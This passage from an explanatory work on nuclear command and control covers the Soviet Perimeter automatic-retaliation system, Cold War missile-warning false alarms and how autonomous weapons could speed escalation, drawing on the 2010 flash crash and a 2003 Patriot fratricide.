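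Predelegation increased the number of people who could start a nuclear war without permission, though each of them could also decide not to launch. Perimeter needed only a few trusted people, but it gave local crews no chance to stop a mistaken order. The Soviets probably preferred it as much for political reasons as for technical ones. Akhromeev told Hines that in the early 1970s the General Staff had set out to ensure absolute control over nuclear weapons, and a leadership with that priority would hardly want to give its generals launch authority.

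### The case for a machine that retaliates

Retaliation cannot save a country that has already been destroyed, so a surviving leader might decide against it. An attacker who expects such hesitation may not be deterred. Leonid Brezhnev, the Soviet leader, seemed to hesitate even in a 1972 exercise that Danilevich described. Brezhnev was told that a simulated American strike had killed 80 million of his citizens. Officers then gave him a real button to push, which would launch a few missiles with dummy warheads or none at all. He turned pale, his hand trembled, and he asked his defence minister several times whether this was definitely an exercise.

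Schelling's remedy for this kind of problem was to give up the ability to back down. Suppose two drivers race towards each other, and the first to swerve loses. If one visibly throws the steering wheel out of the window, the other has to swerve to avoid a crash. An automatic launch system would similarly commit a country to its nuclear threat, because a computer would carry it out regardless of the consequences.

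In *On Thermonuclear War* (1960), the American strategist Herman Kahn imagined an extreme form of automated retaliation, a doomsday machine whose computer would set off enough bombs to destroy the world if the Soviet Union committed some specified act. Kahn wanted a deterrent to be frightening, inexorable, persuasive, cheap, unlikely to go off by accident, and controllable. He thought the machine could meet every requirement except control, and he rejected it because a single failure of deterrence would kill everybody. Perimeter was far more modest, since it would have launched only the missiles the Soviet Union already had.

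Yarynich defended Perimeter on different grounds, arguing that it protected the world from hasty decisions by Soviet leaders because it gave them an alternative to launch on warning. Launch on warning means retaliating on sensor evidence of an attack before any warhead has exploded. By Korobushin's timings, satellites would detect an American launch about 30 minutes before impact, and radar would confirm it about 14 minutes before the first explosion. An order took 13 seconds to reach the launch sites. That left the leaders a little over ten minutes after confirmation to decide. With Perimeter switched on, they could wait, and if the alarm was false, nothing would explode and they could switch it off.

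The best argument for Perimeter is that leaders can wait calmly if they trust the system to retaliate. This supports a reliable back-up more than an automatic one, because leaders could place the same trust in a bunker crew.

It is also hard to tell whether Soviet leaders would have waited. Podvig thinks they were under little pressure to launch early in any case, because their plans required hitting only a fairly small number of targets. One Soviet document assumed that just 15 percent of mobile launchers would survive an attack but could still destroy 80 targets in the United States. Korobushin, however, said that his forces had prepared to launch before the American warheads landed. Surikov told Hines that the basic Soviet posture was to strike first, because knowledgeable officials did not believe their systems could ride out an attack. If Korobushin and Surikov were right, some of the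 men who knew the back-up systems best did not trust them enough to wait.

### The price of a misfire

An automatic trigger could launch a mistaken retaliation even when working as designed. If one warhead exploded near Moscow by accident during a crisis and destroyed communications there, the sensors would detect a nuclear explosion and the line to the General Staff would be dead, meeting both conditions for a launch. Podvig reports that Soviet leaders might have presumed a single explosion was an accident and chosen not to retaliate. The trigger would have removed that choice. Korobushin said the system was normally off, but it would be on in a crisis like this one.

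A hypothetical example shows how reliable an automatic retaliation system would have to be. Suppose a country faces a 0.5 percent chance of nuclear attack each year, and the system cuts this to 0.2 percent. If launching by mistake is as bad as suffering an attack, the system is worth having only if its yearly chance of misfiring is below 0.3 percent. If that chance is 0.1 percent, the risk of an attack or a mistaken launch over 40 years falls from about 18 percent to 11 percent, but if it is 0.5 percent, the risk rises to about 24 percent.

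Switching the system on only in crises makes the standard easier to meet. If a crisis comes once in ten years, the system can misfire in up to 3 percent of crises before it does more harm than good. But nobody could confirm from experience that it met even that standard. Forty years without a misfire would still be consistent with a true rate of about 7 percent a year. Showing with reasonable confidence that the rate was below 0.3 percent would take roughly a thousand years without a misfire.

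Engineers can test components and calculate how often they fail. According to Podvig, Soviet designers aimed to make an unauthorised launch about as unlikely as a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. But that standard did not cover an authorised system acting on misleading evidence, such as the Soviet satellite reports of a non-existent American attack in September 1983.

The sum also holds only if the rival knows about the system, and the Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret. A secret system cannot deter an attack, so the chance of one would have stayed at 0.5 percent, and any risk of misfiring would have brought no benefit in return. Stanley Kubrick's film *Dr. Strangelove* (1964) satirises this problem, with the Soviet Union building a doomsday machine that it has not yet announced. The officials who proposed telling the United States about Perimeter had recognised the problem.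 But the United States might not have believed an announcement, as it was sceptical when the Soviet Union promised in 1982 not to use nuclear weapons first.

Perimeter could have provided the benefit Yarynich described even if it was kept secret, because only Soviet leaders had to know about the back-up to be reassured by it. A secret Perimeter therefore makes some sense as a way to reassure them, but almost none as a way to deter the United States.

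### Testing the threat on British politicians

No government is known to have threatened another with an automated nuclear system, so the commitment argument has no historical test. *Out of the Loop* (Schwartz and Horowitz, 2025) tested it with survey experiments. In the scenario, set in 2030, Russia has invaded Estonia and President Putin warns NATO not to attack Russian forces there with missiles or strike aircraft.

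All participants first read an ambiguous version of the warning that did not mention nuclear use, then one in which Putin explicitly threatened to launch at least one nuclear weapon if NATO crossed this line. In some versions of the threat, people kept control of the launch. In others, an AI system would launch automatically when Russian sensors detected NATO missiles or aircraft. Participants estimated how likely Russia was to use a nuclear weapon and said whether Britain should still cross the line.

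In the first study, in September 2023, 800 members of the British public each read one of the two explicit threats. After the ambiguous warning, 35 percent thought Russia would probably use a nuclear weapon if NATO crossed the line, compared with 56 percent after an explicit threat. Support for crossing it fell from 54 to 45 percent. The explicit threat had a greater effect when a machine, rather than Putin, controlled the launch. People then put the chance of nuclear use about 12 percentage points higher and the chance of an accidental launch about 13 points higher, and 20 percent strongly opposed crossing the line, compared with 10.9 percent when Putin kept control.

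The wording may have helped the automated threat make people back down. In the automated version, people read that a computer, rather than Putin, would make the final decision. Schwartz and Horowitz left that detail out of a second study of about 1,060 people in February 2024. People still found the automated threat more believable, but its advantage in making them back down was no longer statistically significant.

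In October 2024 they put the second study's wording to 117 members of the British Parliament, each of whom read all three versions:

| Average answer from MPs | Ambiguous warning | Explicit threat, human control | Explicit threat, automated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that Russia uses a nuclear weapon if NATO crosses the line | 34.3% | 38.5% | 39.1% |
| Opposition to crossing the line, on a seven-point scale | 2.5 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
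| Chance of accidental nuclear use | not reported | 26.3% | 28.2% |

The MPs did not find the automated threat significantly more believable than the human one, or an accident significantly more likely, but they were slightly more inclined to give in to the automated threat. Support for crossing the line was about 9 percentage points lower, equivalent to roughly ten of the 117 MPs.

Schwartz and Horowitz acknowledge that the results are somewhat inconsistent. The public found automation more believable but did not reliably back down, while the MPs backed down a little without finding it more believable. They suggest that the MPs may have been less sure of their estimates when a machine was involved and wanted to avoid the worst case, or that they thought backing down would be easier to justify to voters. The experiments did not test either explanation.

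The studies modestly support Schelling's logic, though under conditions that favoured it. Participants were told that British and American intelligence had confirmed that the system was switched on, which removes the secrecy problem. The imaginary system also supported an invasion and responded to conventional weapons, whereas Perimeter was meant to avenge a nuclear attack. But in the first study, explicit threats made the public more willing to raise military spending and less willing to give up Britain's own nuclear weapons, an example of the security dilemma.

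### Perimeter today and its possible successors

Russia still has Perimeter, as the commander of its missile forces confirmed in 2011, and Russian politicians have since used the system's reputation. In July 2025, during an online quarrel with President Trump, the former Russian president Dmitry Medvedev alluded to the dangers of the Dead Hand, as Perimeter is also known. Trump responded on 1 August by announcing that he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move. Medvedev's remark revealed nothing about how the system works, but this vague reference was enough to prompt at least a public announcement of a military response.

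In September 2026 three media outlets reported on a command centre inside Kosvinsky Kamen, a mountain in the Urals. Danwatch's *Military documents reveal how Russia has reactivated a top-secret doomsday system* (2026) drew on military procurement documents. These recorded large deliveries of building materials to the site between 2018 and 2024, according to Yesina's *Russia Has Modernised the Perimeter Nuclear Retaliation System* (2026) in Rossiyskaya Gazeta. The American arms-control scholar Jeffrey Lewis took the work as a sign that Russia was worried about growing American capabilities. The Insider's *Times report says Russia reactivated its “Dead Hand” nuclear retaliation system* (2026) also reports Podvig's objection that Russia could not reactivate a system it had never permanently switched off.

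Podvig (2026), in *Is the Dead Hand back?*, accepts that Russia has carried out a major upgrade of the bunker, but he sees no sign that it changed the basic principles of Russian command and control. He regards a command system that can survive an attack as a normal part of any nuclear force. His reading seems the safer one, because deliveries of building materials are good evidence of a stronger bunker but cannot show whether the people inside it still make the decision to retaliate.

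In 2019 two American specialists in nuclear strategy, Adam Lowther and Curtis McGiffin, argued in "America Needs a 'Dead Hand'" that hypersonic weapons and stealthy cruise missiles were leaving a president too little time to respond. They suggested an AI-based system that would detect an attack, select a response that leaders had approved beforehand, and direct the forces to carry it out. Despite the title, their system would have to act within the warning time, when the evidence is weakest, whereas Perimeter let leaders wait until warheads had exploded.

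The proposal found little support. Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who then headed the Pentagon's AI centre and was keen on military AI in general, rejected it after reading the article. Jessica Cox and Heather Williams, quoted by Schwartz and Horowitz, believe that AI can strengthen nuclear deterrence in other ways, but insist on a "human in the loop" for any decision to use nuclear weapons. Critics also point out that an AI system would have almost no data on nuclear war to learn from, and that an enemy might hack the system. In war games by Jacquelyn Schneider and colleagues, many players who could exploit a weakness in a rival's nuclear command system did so.

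The United States can safely refuse to automate retaliation because its submarines would survive a surprise attack and it has several ways of reaching them. It has since joined Britain, France and China in pledging to keep humans in control of nuclear launches. States that doubt they could retaliate after a first strike should be more tempted to automate, as Horowitz and colleagues expected, and the Soviet case partly supports this. North Korea is an obvious candidate today because it has a small arsenal and its leader has good reason to fear a decapitating strike. A law it passed in September 2022 requires a nuclear strike "automatically and immediately" if an attack endangers its command system, though this may well refer to standing orders for officers rather than to a machine.

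Drones can also lose contact with the people in charge. For Perimeter, a lost connection to Moscow mattered only if leaders had already switched the system on in a grave crisis and there was evidence of nuclear explosions. An army that lets its drones choose targets whenever jamming cuts the link, by contrast, delegates the decision routinely, and its enemy can trigger that delegation at will.

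## What happened when nuclear warning systems raised false alarms?

Both superpowers built networks of satellites, radars and computers to detect a missile attack, and these networks repeatedly reported attacks that were not happening. The best-known false alarms came in November 1979, June 1980, September 1983 and January 1995. Each time, people recognised the mistake before anyone ordered a launch. The records suggest that several people usually had other evidence to check and at least a few minutes to check it, although campaigners often cite these episodes as proof that one person's good sense can be all that prevents a computer error from starting a nuclear war.

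### Exercise data, November 1979

The American warning system used satellites to detect the heat of a missile's engine, then ground radars to detect the missile itself. NORAD, the joint American and Canadian command inside Cheyenne Mountain in Colorado, analysed the data and sent the results to the Pentagon, a back-up post in Maryland and Strategic Air Command, which controlled the bombers and land-based missiles. All three also received some of the data directly.

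*Recent False Alerts from the Nation's Missile Attack Warning System* (Hart and Goldwater, 1980), a report by two US senators, describes three levels of conference call for judging an alarm. Duty officers held the first. The second, a "threat assessment conference", brought in more senior people such as the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The third would have included the president, but nobody had ever called one when the report was written.

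On 9 November 1979, software simulating a Soviet attack got into NORAD's live warning display, which showed more than 200 submarine-launched missiles on their way. In less than a minute, officers at Strategic Air Command and the Pentagon noticed that the satellites and radars were working normally and had detected nothing. A threat assessment conference concluded in under six minutes that the attack was not real. The Air Force Historical Foundation's *November 9, 1979* puts the time at eight minutes, counting from the first appearance of the test data to NORAD's verdict. NORAD had asked for a separate computer for testing but had not received one, for lack of funds. In *NORAD False Alarm* (1979), William Odom, a White House military assistant, recommended that President Carter see Defence Secretary Harold Brown's full explanation.

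By then ten fighters had taken off, and so had the president's airborne command post, without the president aboard. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *Close Calls with Nuclear Weapons* (2015) adds that missile crews went on the highest alert and bomber crews boarded their aircraft. But Brown told Carter that no American nuclear forces had increased their alert. Brown had an obvious interest in sounding reassuring, but he was writing privately to the president within two weeks of the event. The 2015 account may have merged this alarm with the one seven months later, when bomber crews did board their aircraft.

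The Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, read about the incident and wrote to Carter that it was "fraught with a tremendous danger". According to the National Security Archive's *The 3 A.M. Phone Call* (2012), the Americans replied that his message was "inaccurate and unacceptable". Marshall Shulman, the State Department's adviser on Soviet policy, thought the reply was insulting. He noted that such alerts were not rare and that the complacency about them disturbed him.

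### A faulty chip, June 1980

NORAD constantly sent filler messages to the other command posts to check that the lines were working. The messages had the same format as a real warning, with zeros where the number of missiles would go. In the spring of 1980, a 46-cent chip began replacing some of the zeros with twos.

At 2:26 a.m. on 3 June, the display at Strategic Air Command showed two submarine-launched missiles, and the count soon jumped to 200. Within two minutes, bomber crews had orders to go to their aircraft and start the engines. The Department of Defense's *False Missile Alert* (1980), Brown's report to Carter, states that the display showed 2,020 intercontinental missiles after six minutes, and that after twelve the Pentagon's screens began to show 200 missiles, then another 220 that had supposedly already landed.

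Officers at every post had concluded within minutes that the data were wrong. No sensor had detected a launch, the numbers did not fit the pattern of a real attack, and different posts were seeing different numbers. NORAD's own screens, which received the data by another route, showed nothing. The Pentagon's duty officer still called a threat assessment conference, largely to make sure everyone knew there was no threat. That call automatically triggered other preparations, and an airborne command post in the Pacific took off after NORAD had already confirmed that there was no attack. The conference ended 32 minutes after the first false display.

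Robert Gates, later director of the CIA, described a false alarm that probably happened the same night. In his account, Odom woke his boss, the national security adviser Zbigniew Brzezinski, at three in the morning to report 250 Soviet missiles, then called back to say there were 2,200. Brzezinski was a minute away from calling the president when Odom called a third time to say that other warning systems showed nothing. The National Security Archive originally dated this to November 1979, while Kimball (2019) dates it to 3 June 1980. The June date better fits the hour, the length of the alarm and the numbers on the screens. The National Security Archive has also quoted Odom as saying that he monitored that night's conference call and found it "eerie".

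Gates was repeating what Brzezinski had told him, so the account may be embellished. If it is broadly right, Brzezinski, the man best placed to advise the president, still believed an attack was under way some time after the duty officers had stopped believing it.

On 6 June, NORAD ran its computers in the same configuration to find the fault, which set off the alarm again. New software meant to catch a repeat did not immediately identify the false alarm. Bomber crews started their engines a second time, and the alert lasted 17 minutes.

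### Did Stanislav Petrov save the world?

Shortly after midnight on 26 September 1983, a computer at the command centre for Soviet early-warning satellites reported the launch of an American missile. A few minutes later it reported more, five in all, enough to raise a "missile attack" warning. The crew on duty checked the equipment and software and found no malfunction, but the picture they could see from the satellite's sensors did not confirm the launches. The officer in charge, Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov, reported that the alarm was false. He seems to have decided within minutes, though there is no minute-by-minute record like the American ones.

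Petrov later explained that a surprise attack was unlikely even at a tense time, and that a real one would not have started with a handful of missiles. He also distrusted the satellite system, which had entered service only the previous December and was known for false alarms. An official commission reportedly found that the software had mishandled the signal in difficult lighting conditions.

According to NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World*, Petrov's decision to reject the alarm "may have saved the world from an all-out nuclear war". Popular versions often drop the "may", but that stronger claim is true only if his superiors would otherwise have accepted the alarm and Soviet leaders would then have launched on the warning alone.

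Podvig finds no evidence that Petrov kept the alarm to himself, or that officers at the General Staff took it for an attack or considered acting on it. The first alarm apparently went automatically up the whole chain to the General Staff, so Petrov could not have withheld it. The General Staff received alarms fairly regularly. Even if its officers had taken this one for an attack, the normal procedure would have let the leadership issue only the preliminary command until nuclear explosions confirmed the attack, and there would have been none.

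Podvig acknowledges that this account is weakened by the Soviet record, which consists mostly of memoirs, interviews and semi-official histories. Korobushin, the missile general who spoke to Hines, said that Soviet forces had prepared to launch before American warheads landed. The alarm also came three weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner, killing 269 people. Soviet leaders already expected the worst of Washington and might have reacted badly to a confirmed warning, even without launching anything.

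Petrov made a sound judgement that helped others reach the right answer. The claim that he alone prevented a nuclear war assumes that everyone above him would have failed, and there is no good evidence for that. He does not appear to have made the claim himself.

The Soviet Union had other false alarms in the 1970s. In January 1978, the commander of a radar unit in the Far East was demonstrating his equipment to a visiting party official and ran the computer in training mode without telling his superiors. The General Staff received a warning of a missile attack from China. An army command centre cancelled the warning about seven minutes before the missiles would have landed, and nobody started the procedure for retaliation. In the mid-1970s, a malfunction sent an order to go on combat alert to about thirty command centres of the missile forces. Only one obeyed. The others realised that the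 order was a mistake, but they might also have ignored a genuine one.

### The Norwegian rocket, January 1995

On 25 January 1995, scientists launched a research rocket from Andøya in northern Norway to study the upper atmosphere. It was much larger than earlier rockets from the site, and it climbed towards the North Pole to about 1,500 kilometres, in view of a Russian early-warning radar on the Kola peninsula. Norway had announced the launch in advance, but the notice probably never reached the radar's operators. By all indications, the system generated an alarm, and word of the launch reached at least one command centre in Moscow.

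President Yeltsin announced the following day that he had used his nuclear briefcase to confer with his military chiefs. Many accounts treat this as the only time a leader has activated one in response to an alarm. Podvig doubts that Yeltsin used it. He reports that no disinterested, knowledgeable source has confirmed the story, and there is some evidence that officials demonstrated the briefcase to Yeltsin the day after the launch. Even if Yeltsin did use it, no account describes him sending the preliminary command.

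Because of this dispute, it is impossible to say how long the Russians took to dismiss the alarm or who dismissed it. The cause of the alarm is clearer. The radar had correctly detected a large rocket, but the operators had no notice telling them whose it was, so better sensors would not have helped much. Norway changed its notification procedures afterwards.

### How much should anyone believe an alarm?

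The chance that an alarm is genuine depends heavily on the base rate, which is how likely an attack was before the alarm sounded. Suppose a satellite system detects 99 percent of real attacks and gives one false alarm a year, and the chance of an attack on an ordinary day is 1 in 100,000. Over ten million ordinary days, the system would detect 99 of 100 attacks and give about 27,400 false alarms. Only 99 of roughly 27,500 alarms, or about 0.4 percent, would be genuine.

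If a crisis raised the chance of an attack to 1 in 100 each day, the same equipment would again detect 99 attacks over 10,000 such days. It would raise only about 27 false alarms, so 78.5 percent of its alarms would be genuine.

A second sensor makes a large difference. In the table, radars check the satellites' report. They detect 99 percent of real attacks and wrongly confirm 1 percent of false alarms, and their errors are independent of the satellites' errors.

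| Chance that an attack is under way | Ordinary day | Crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Before any alarm | 0.001% | 1% |
| Satellites raise an alarm | 0.36% | 78.5% |
| Satellites raise an alarm, radars detect nothing | 0.004% | 3.6% |
| Satellites raise an alarm, radars confirm it | 26% | 99.7% |

One false alarm a year is a low estimate for anything short of a major alert. Hart and Goldwater counted 78 conferences held in 1979 to evaluate detections that might have threatened North America, and 69 more in the first half of 1980. At 78 false alarms a year, even an alarm during a crisis would have only about a 4.5 percent chance of being genuine. Threat assessment conferences were much rarer, with four between October 1979 and June 1980.

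In these terms, it was reasonable for Petrov and the American duty officers to give an alarm little weight when it came without a crisis or a second sensor to support it. But this habit can also lead people to dismiss a real attack. On 7 December 1941, American radar operators in Hawaii detected the Japanese aircraft approaching Pearl Harbor, and an officer assumed that they were American bombers due that morning. In 1980, Brown told Carter that repeated false alarms must not lead people to ignore a real one.

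A machine with a fixed threshold cannot make this adjustment. If its designers programmed it to retaliate at every satellite alarm because such alarms are usually genuine in a crisis, more than 99 in 100 of its launches on ordinary days would be mistakes. Horowitz and colleagues make the related point that rule-based automation can be very reliable in predictable settings but often performs poorly in situations its rules don't cover.

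Designers could instead give the machine an estimate of how likely an attack is and let it calculate the chance that an alarm is genuine, which it would probably do better than a frightened officer. But someone has to supply the estimate, and no instrument can measure whether the true daily chance of an attack in a crisis is 1 in 100 or 1 in 1,000. The same alarm has a 78.5 percent chance of being genuine in the first case and a 27 percent chance in the second. People have this problem too, because the calculation doesn't help them guess a rival's intentions, and in a crisis they may well guess too high.

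The Americans dealt with uncertain warnings partly by requiring less certainty for steps they could reverse. Starting a bomber's engines does little harm if the alarm is false and may save the aircraft if it is real. But the other side may notice. When journalists asked in 1980 whether an American alert might set off a Soviet one, and so on, an unnamed defence official could only hope that the Soviets had equally good safeguards.

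### Are such accidents normal?

In *Normal Accidents* (1984), the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems will have serious accidents however well people run them. Their parts interact in ways that nobody planned, which Perrow called complexity, and one failure leads to the next too quickly for anyone to step in, which he called tight coupling. Adding safety devices can make matters worse, because each one is another part that can interact with the rest. The alarms of June 1980 fit this argument well. NORAD sent the filler messages as a safety check, and a bad chip made them report 200 missiles. The attempt to find the fault then caused another alarm.

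Researchers at Berkeley, including Todd La Porte and Karlene Roberts, were more optimistic. They studied aircraft carriers and air traffic control, where people had run dangerous operations for years with remarkably few disasters. They credited leaders who put safety first, back-ups for people and equipment, constant training and a habit of learning from small errors. Brown took a similar view of the November alarm, telling Carter that "the systems worked as designed" and corrected errors before they could cascade. Hart and Goldwater likewise denied that the United States had come close to nuclear war in June.

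The political scientist Scott Sagan tested both theories against the American nuclear record in *The Limits of Safety* (1993) and sided mostly with Perrow. He argued that officials blamed a chip or a tape for problems caused by how they had designed and managed the system. He added that the officers might have reacted more strongly if a false alarm had coincided with a Soviet missile test.

That coincidence was plausible. On 15 March 1980, the Soviet Union launched four missiles from submarines near the Kuril Islands as part of its troop training. One missile's possible flight path included Alaska, Canada and the tip of Oregon, according to the White House's *Threat Assessment Conference Call on Missile Warning* (1980). The threat assessment conference ended after five minutes, once it was clear that the missiles were coming down in Kamchatka. Had the chip failed that night, officers would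 have seen hundreds of missiles on their screens while the sensors detected a real Soviet launch.

The record on learning from false alarms is mixed. After the November 1979 alarm, NORAD's commander assured the Air Force that new safeguards would prevent a repetition. They may have stopped test data from causing another false alarm, especially once NORAD had a separate test centre, which cost $16 million. But three more false alarms, from a different cause, followed within three months of his assurance. GAO's *NORAD's Missile Warning System* (1981) traced the wider computer problems to divided management and to an order that NORAD use standard military computers unsuited to its work. In 1985 GAO told Congress that false events were still occurring.

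Some of the repairs were still sensible. NORAD gained a display of what it was sending to the other command posts, which it previously could not see. It also stopped using blank attack warnings to test its lines. Under most conditions, Strategic Air Command's duty officer now had to compare NORAD's data with the direct sensor data before sending crews to their aircraft.

Sagan seems right that no organisation was going to eliminate false alarms from such a system. But governments have more choice over whether a false alarm can lead to a launch than the phrase "normal accident" implies. Soviet planners could not prevent their satellites from mistaking sunlight for missiles, but they could decide to wait for explosions before retaliating, which in Perrow's terms loosened the coupling between warning and launch.

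### What a record without catastrophe proves

No false alarm has led to a nuclear launch, and optimists and pessimists both cite this record. But four alarms are too few to show how likely a launch was. If each had carried a 50 percent chance of causing one, all four would still have ended safely about one time in sixteen. Nobody thinks the chance was that high, but that judgment depends on what we know about the procedures, because the outcomes alone cannot rule it out. The record also suffers from selection bias, since historians would probably not be able to study it if an alarm had led to a general nuclear war.

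A better way to judge a near miss is to count the safeguards still in place when it ended. Suppose a mistaken launch requires five separate checks to fail, and each fails one time in ten. The chance that all five fail is 1 in 100,000. An alarm that gets past the first check still has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting past the other four. By this measure, the alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1983 were less dangerous than their reputation suggests, because the leadership did not meet to consider a launch in any of them.

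Multiplying the checks' failure rates works only if the checks fail independently. A severe crisis could weaken all of them at once by making the officers more nervous, their superiors more likely to believe an alarm, and the leaders more willing to act early. If each check then failed half the time, the chance of all five failing would be about 3 percent. None of the four alarms came during a confrontation like the Cuban missile crisis, so they are weak evidence of how the same people would have behaved in one.

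People caught these false alarms when they had evidence from a source that the error had not affected, enough time to consult it, and colleagues who could overrule a bad judgement. Without these, having a person watch the screen would have achieved much less. Time is the hardest of the three to guarantee. On 3 October 1979 a radar picked up a falling rocket body and reported it as a submarine-launched missile off Oregon. The National Security Archive's *Colonel Odom's "Chilling" Four A.M. Phone Call* (2022) quotes Odom wondering how to use "the remaining four or five minutes".

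Governments can also choose to give up time for checking whether a warning is real. Since 2020, Russia's nuclear doctrine has explicitly allowed a nuclear response to reliable data on a missile launch, and a 2024 revision extended this to a massive attack by aircraft and other weapons. Podvig thinks the wording may be meant mainly to keep adversaries guessing, but he has no doubt that actually adopting launch on warning would make false alarms more dangerous.

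Hart and Goldwater recommended keeping the job of deciding whether the country was under attack separate from the job of responding. The officers they spoke to all agreed, because each task was hard enough alone under such pressure. An autonomous weapon does both jobs in one machine, often in seconds, when it is much easier to check another sensor than to consult another person.

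## How could autonomous weapons make a conflict escalate?

Cold War duty officers usually had a few minutes to check an alarm. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, argue that autonomous weapons would leave no such time. They describe a severe crisis in which two rivals have placed drone swarms (groups of drones that coordinate among themselves) close to each other. A swarm that does not respond until an attack is confirmed may not survive it, so its software has a fraction of a second to evade or shoot back. A glint of sunlight, a sudden manoeuvre or a malfunction could then start a battle that neither government ordered.

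Altmann and Sauer belong to the International Committee for Robot Arms Control and favour a ban. Horowitz and colleagues, writing two years later, took many of the same dangers seriously but left open whether automation makes nuclear war more or less likely overall. The overall effect is hard to judge partly because autonomous weapons could widen a conflict in several ways, and the evidence is much better for some than for others.

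### Decisions faster than people can follow

Suppose the competition over speed that worried Robert Work leads two rival navies to let software decide when to fire. Officers on both sides can still intervene, but by the time they understand one exchange of fire, several more have taken place. Political leaders learn about the battle when it is over. CNAS (2021), an American think tank, notes that Chinese scholars call the point at which combat moves too fast for people to follow a battlefield "singularity", while some Americans call it "hyperwar". It warns that people might then struggle to limit or end a war.

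Autonomous weapons could make a conflict escalate even if people keep control of nuclear weapons, because the pace of the fighting could push leaders to escalate. Horowitz and colleagues point out that a government might do so because it feared losing a conventional war very quickly, or losing without noticing until too late. If it thought its nuclear command system was also at risk, it might even use nuclear weapons first.

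The most direct evidence comes from a wargame described in RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), in which the speed of autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation. One exploratory game cannot show how likely this is in a real war, because its outcome depends on the players and on the designers' assumptions about the machines.

The players also switched their systems between levels of autonomy to signal resolve, which the designers of real weapons might not expect. This resembles Schelling's driver throwing away the steering wheel, except that a rival cannot see a software setting or know whether someone has changed it back. A player who uses autonomy as a signal therefore accepts a greater risk of an unwanted battle to make a threat that the other side may not notice.

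### Two systems reacting to each other

Two programs can each follow a sensible rule and together produce an absurd result. Altmann and Sauer cite an out-of-print biology textbook whose price on Amazon reached $23.7 million in April 2011. One seller's program kept its price just below a competitor's, while the competitor's program charged about 1.27 times the first seller's price. Each round of changes raised both prices by about 27 percent until one of the sellers noticed.

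Exchanges between autonomous weapons could escalate by the same arithmetic. The table shows how this would happen if each side answered with 1.5 times the force it had just met, and if machines took two seconds to reply and people took half an hour.

| Replies so far | Force compared with the first attack | Time taken by machines | Time taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.25 times | 4 seconds | 1 hour |
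| 5 | 7.6 times | 10 seconds | 2.5 hours |
| 10 | 58 times | 20 seconds | 5 hours |

Humans and machines would escalate by the same steps, but machines would finish all ten exchanges before anyone had dialled the other side. When people make the decisions, a president who takes an hour to reach the other side by telephone can interrupt the escalation when the force has little more than doubled.

Real forces would eventually run out of weapons. If the first attack used one drone, the tenth reply would need 58, which many armies could send. If it used 100, the tenth reply would need about 5,800 within range, more than most armies could send.

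As in Richardson's model of arms spending, one side can also stop the spiral by holding back, for instance by answering each attack with only 0.6 times the force. Escalation therefore depends partly on what each military lets its machines attack. A Phalanx gun destroys an incoming missile but not the ship that fired it. Two ships defended only by such guns cannot draw each other into a growing battle, but they can if their software is also allowed to strike the launcher.

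Nobody has publicly documented a runaway exchange between two armies' autonomous weapons. The lack of one in Ukraine is weak evidence that the risk is low, because people still pilot most of the drones and the fighting was already intense before autonomous weapons arrived. Grey and Segerie (2025) repeat the warning about feedback between weapons in *The AI Risk Spectrum*, but they illustrate it with financial markets, as Altmann and Sauer do.

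### The flash crash of 2010

Analysts often call this kind of runaway battle a "flash war", a term that CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* also uses. The name comes from the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010, when American share prices collapsed and recovered within about half an hour.

At 2:32 that afternoon, an investment company began using a program to sell 75,000 futures contracts, worth about $4.1 billion and tied to an index of large American companies. The program tried to sell an amount equal to 9 percent of the previous minute's trading, whatever the price, according to the official account by two American regulators, quoted in *The Flash Crash* (Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues, 2010). High-frequency traders, whose computers buy and sell within fractions of a second, bought some of the contracts and quickly sold them on, often to each other. In about 14 seconds they traded more than 27,000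 contracts but bought only about 200 more than they sold, according to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*.

The selling program responded to all this trading as it would to a busy market. During the crash, trading per minute was nearly eight times its level earlier in the day, and a program that sells a fixed share of the trading speeds up in proportion. But few buyers wanted to keep what they bought, and the contract fell 5.1 percent in 13 minutes.

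The exchange's computers then stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Traders could enter, change or cancel orders during the pause, but no sale could go through. Buyers returned, and the price rose 6.4 percent over the next 23 minutes. CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, credited the pause with this recovery. The company had an interest in praising its own safeguard, but the timing supports its claim, especially because the selling program kept running until 2:51.

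The crash did not require any program to malfunction. In the published version of their study, Kirilenko and colleagues find that the fastest traders behaved during the crash much as they had on the three previous days. Those traders and the slower intermediaries together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb the sale. An army could likewise test its drones thoroughly and still be surprised by what happens when they encounter another army's drones.

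However, a person had decided to sell $4.1 billion of contracts on a day when traders were nervous, and the machines made the consequences much worse. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence that automation could turn a skirmish into a battle than that machines would start a war from nothing.

In June 2010 American regulators approved similar "circuit breakers" for individual shares. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) describes a five-minute halt whenever a share's price moved 10 percent within five minutes. A circuit breaker works because the exchange can stop every trader at the same time and has no stake in who wins. Exchanges could also cancel the most distorted trades afterwards.

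Altmann and Sauer point out that no authority stands above states in this way. An army can halt only its own weapons, and an enemy that keeps firing may destroy them during the pause. The army could still install a partial circuit breaker by letting machines intercept missiles on their own but requiring a person to approve any counterattack. In the earlier example, this would reduce one side's automatic reaction to zero, but waiting for approval would give the enemy's launcher more time to fire again.

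### When people trust the machine

A person who must approve each shot can break such a chain only by noticing when the machine is wrong. In 2003, crews of the American Patriot, a system that shoots down aircraft and missiles, had to approve each shot. On the night of 22 March, early in the invasion of Iraq, a crew in Kuwait was watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when a symbol on its radar indicated that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was flying straight at the battery. The crew sent an electronic signal that friendly aircraft answer automatically, got no reply and fired. The target was a British Tornado jet returning to base, and both men aboard died.

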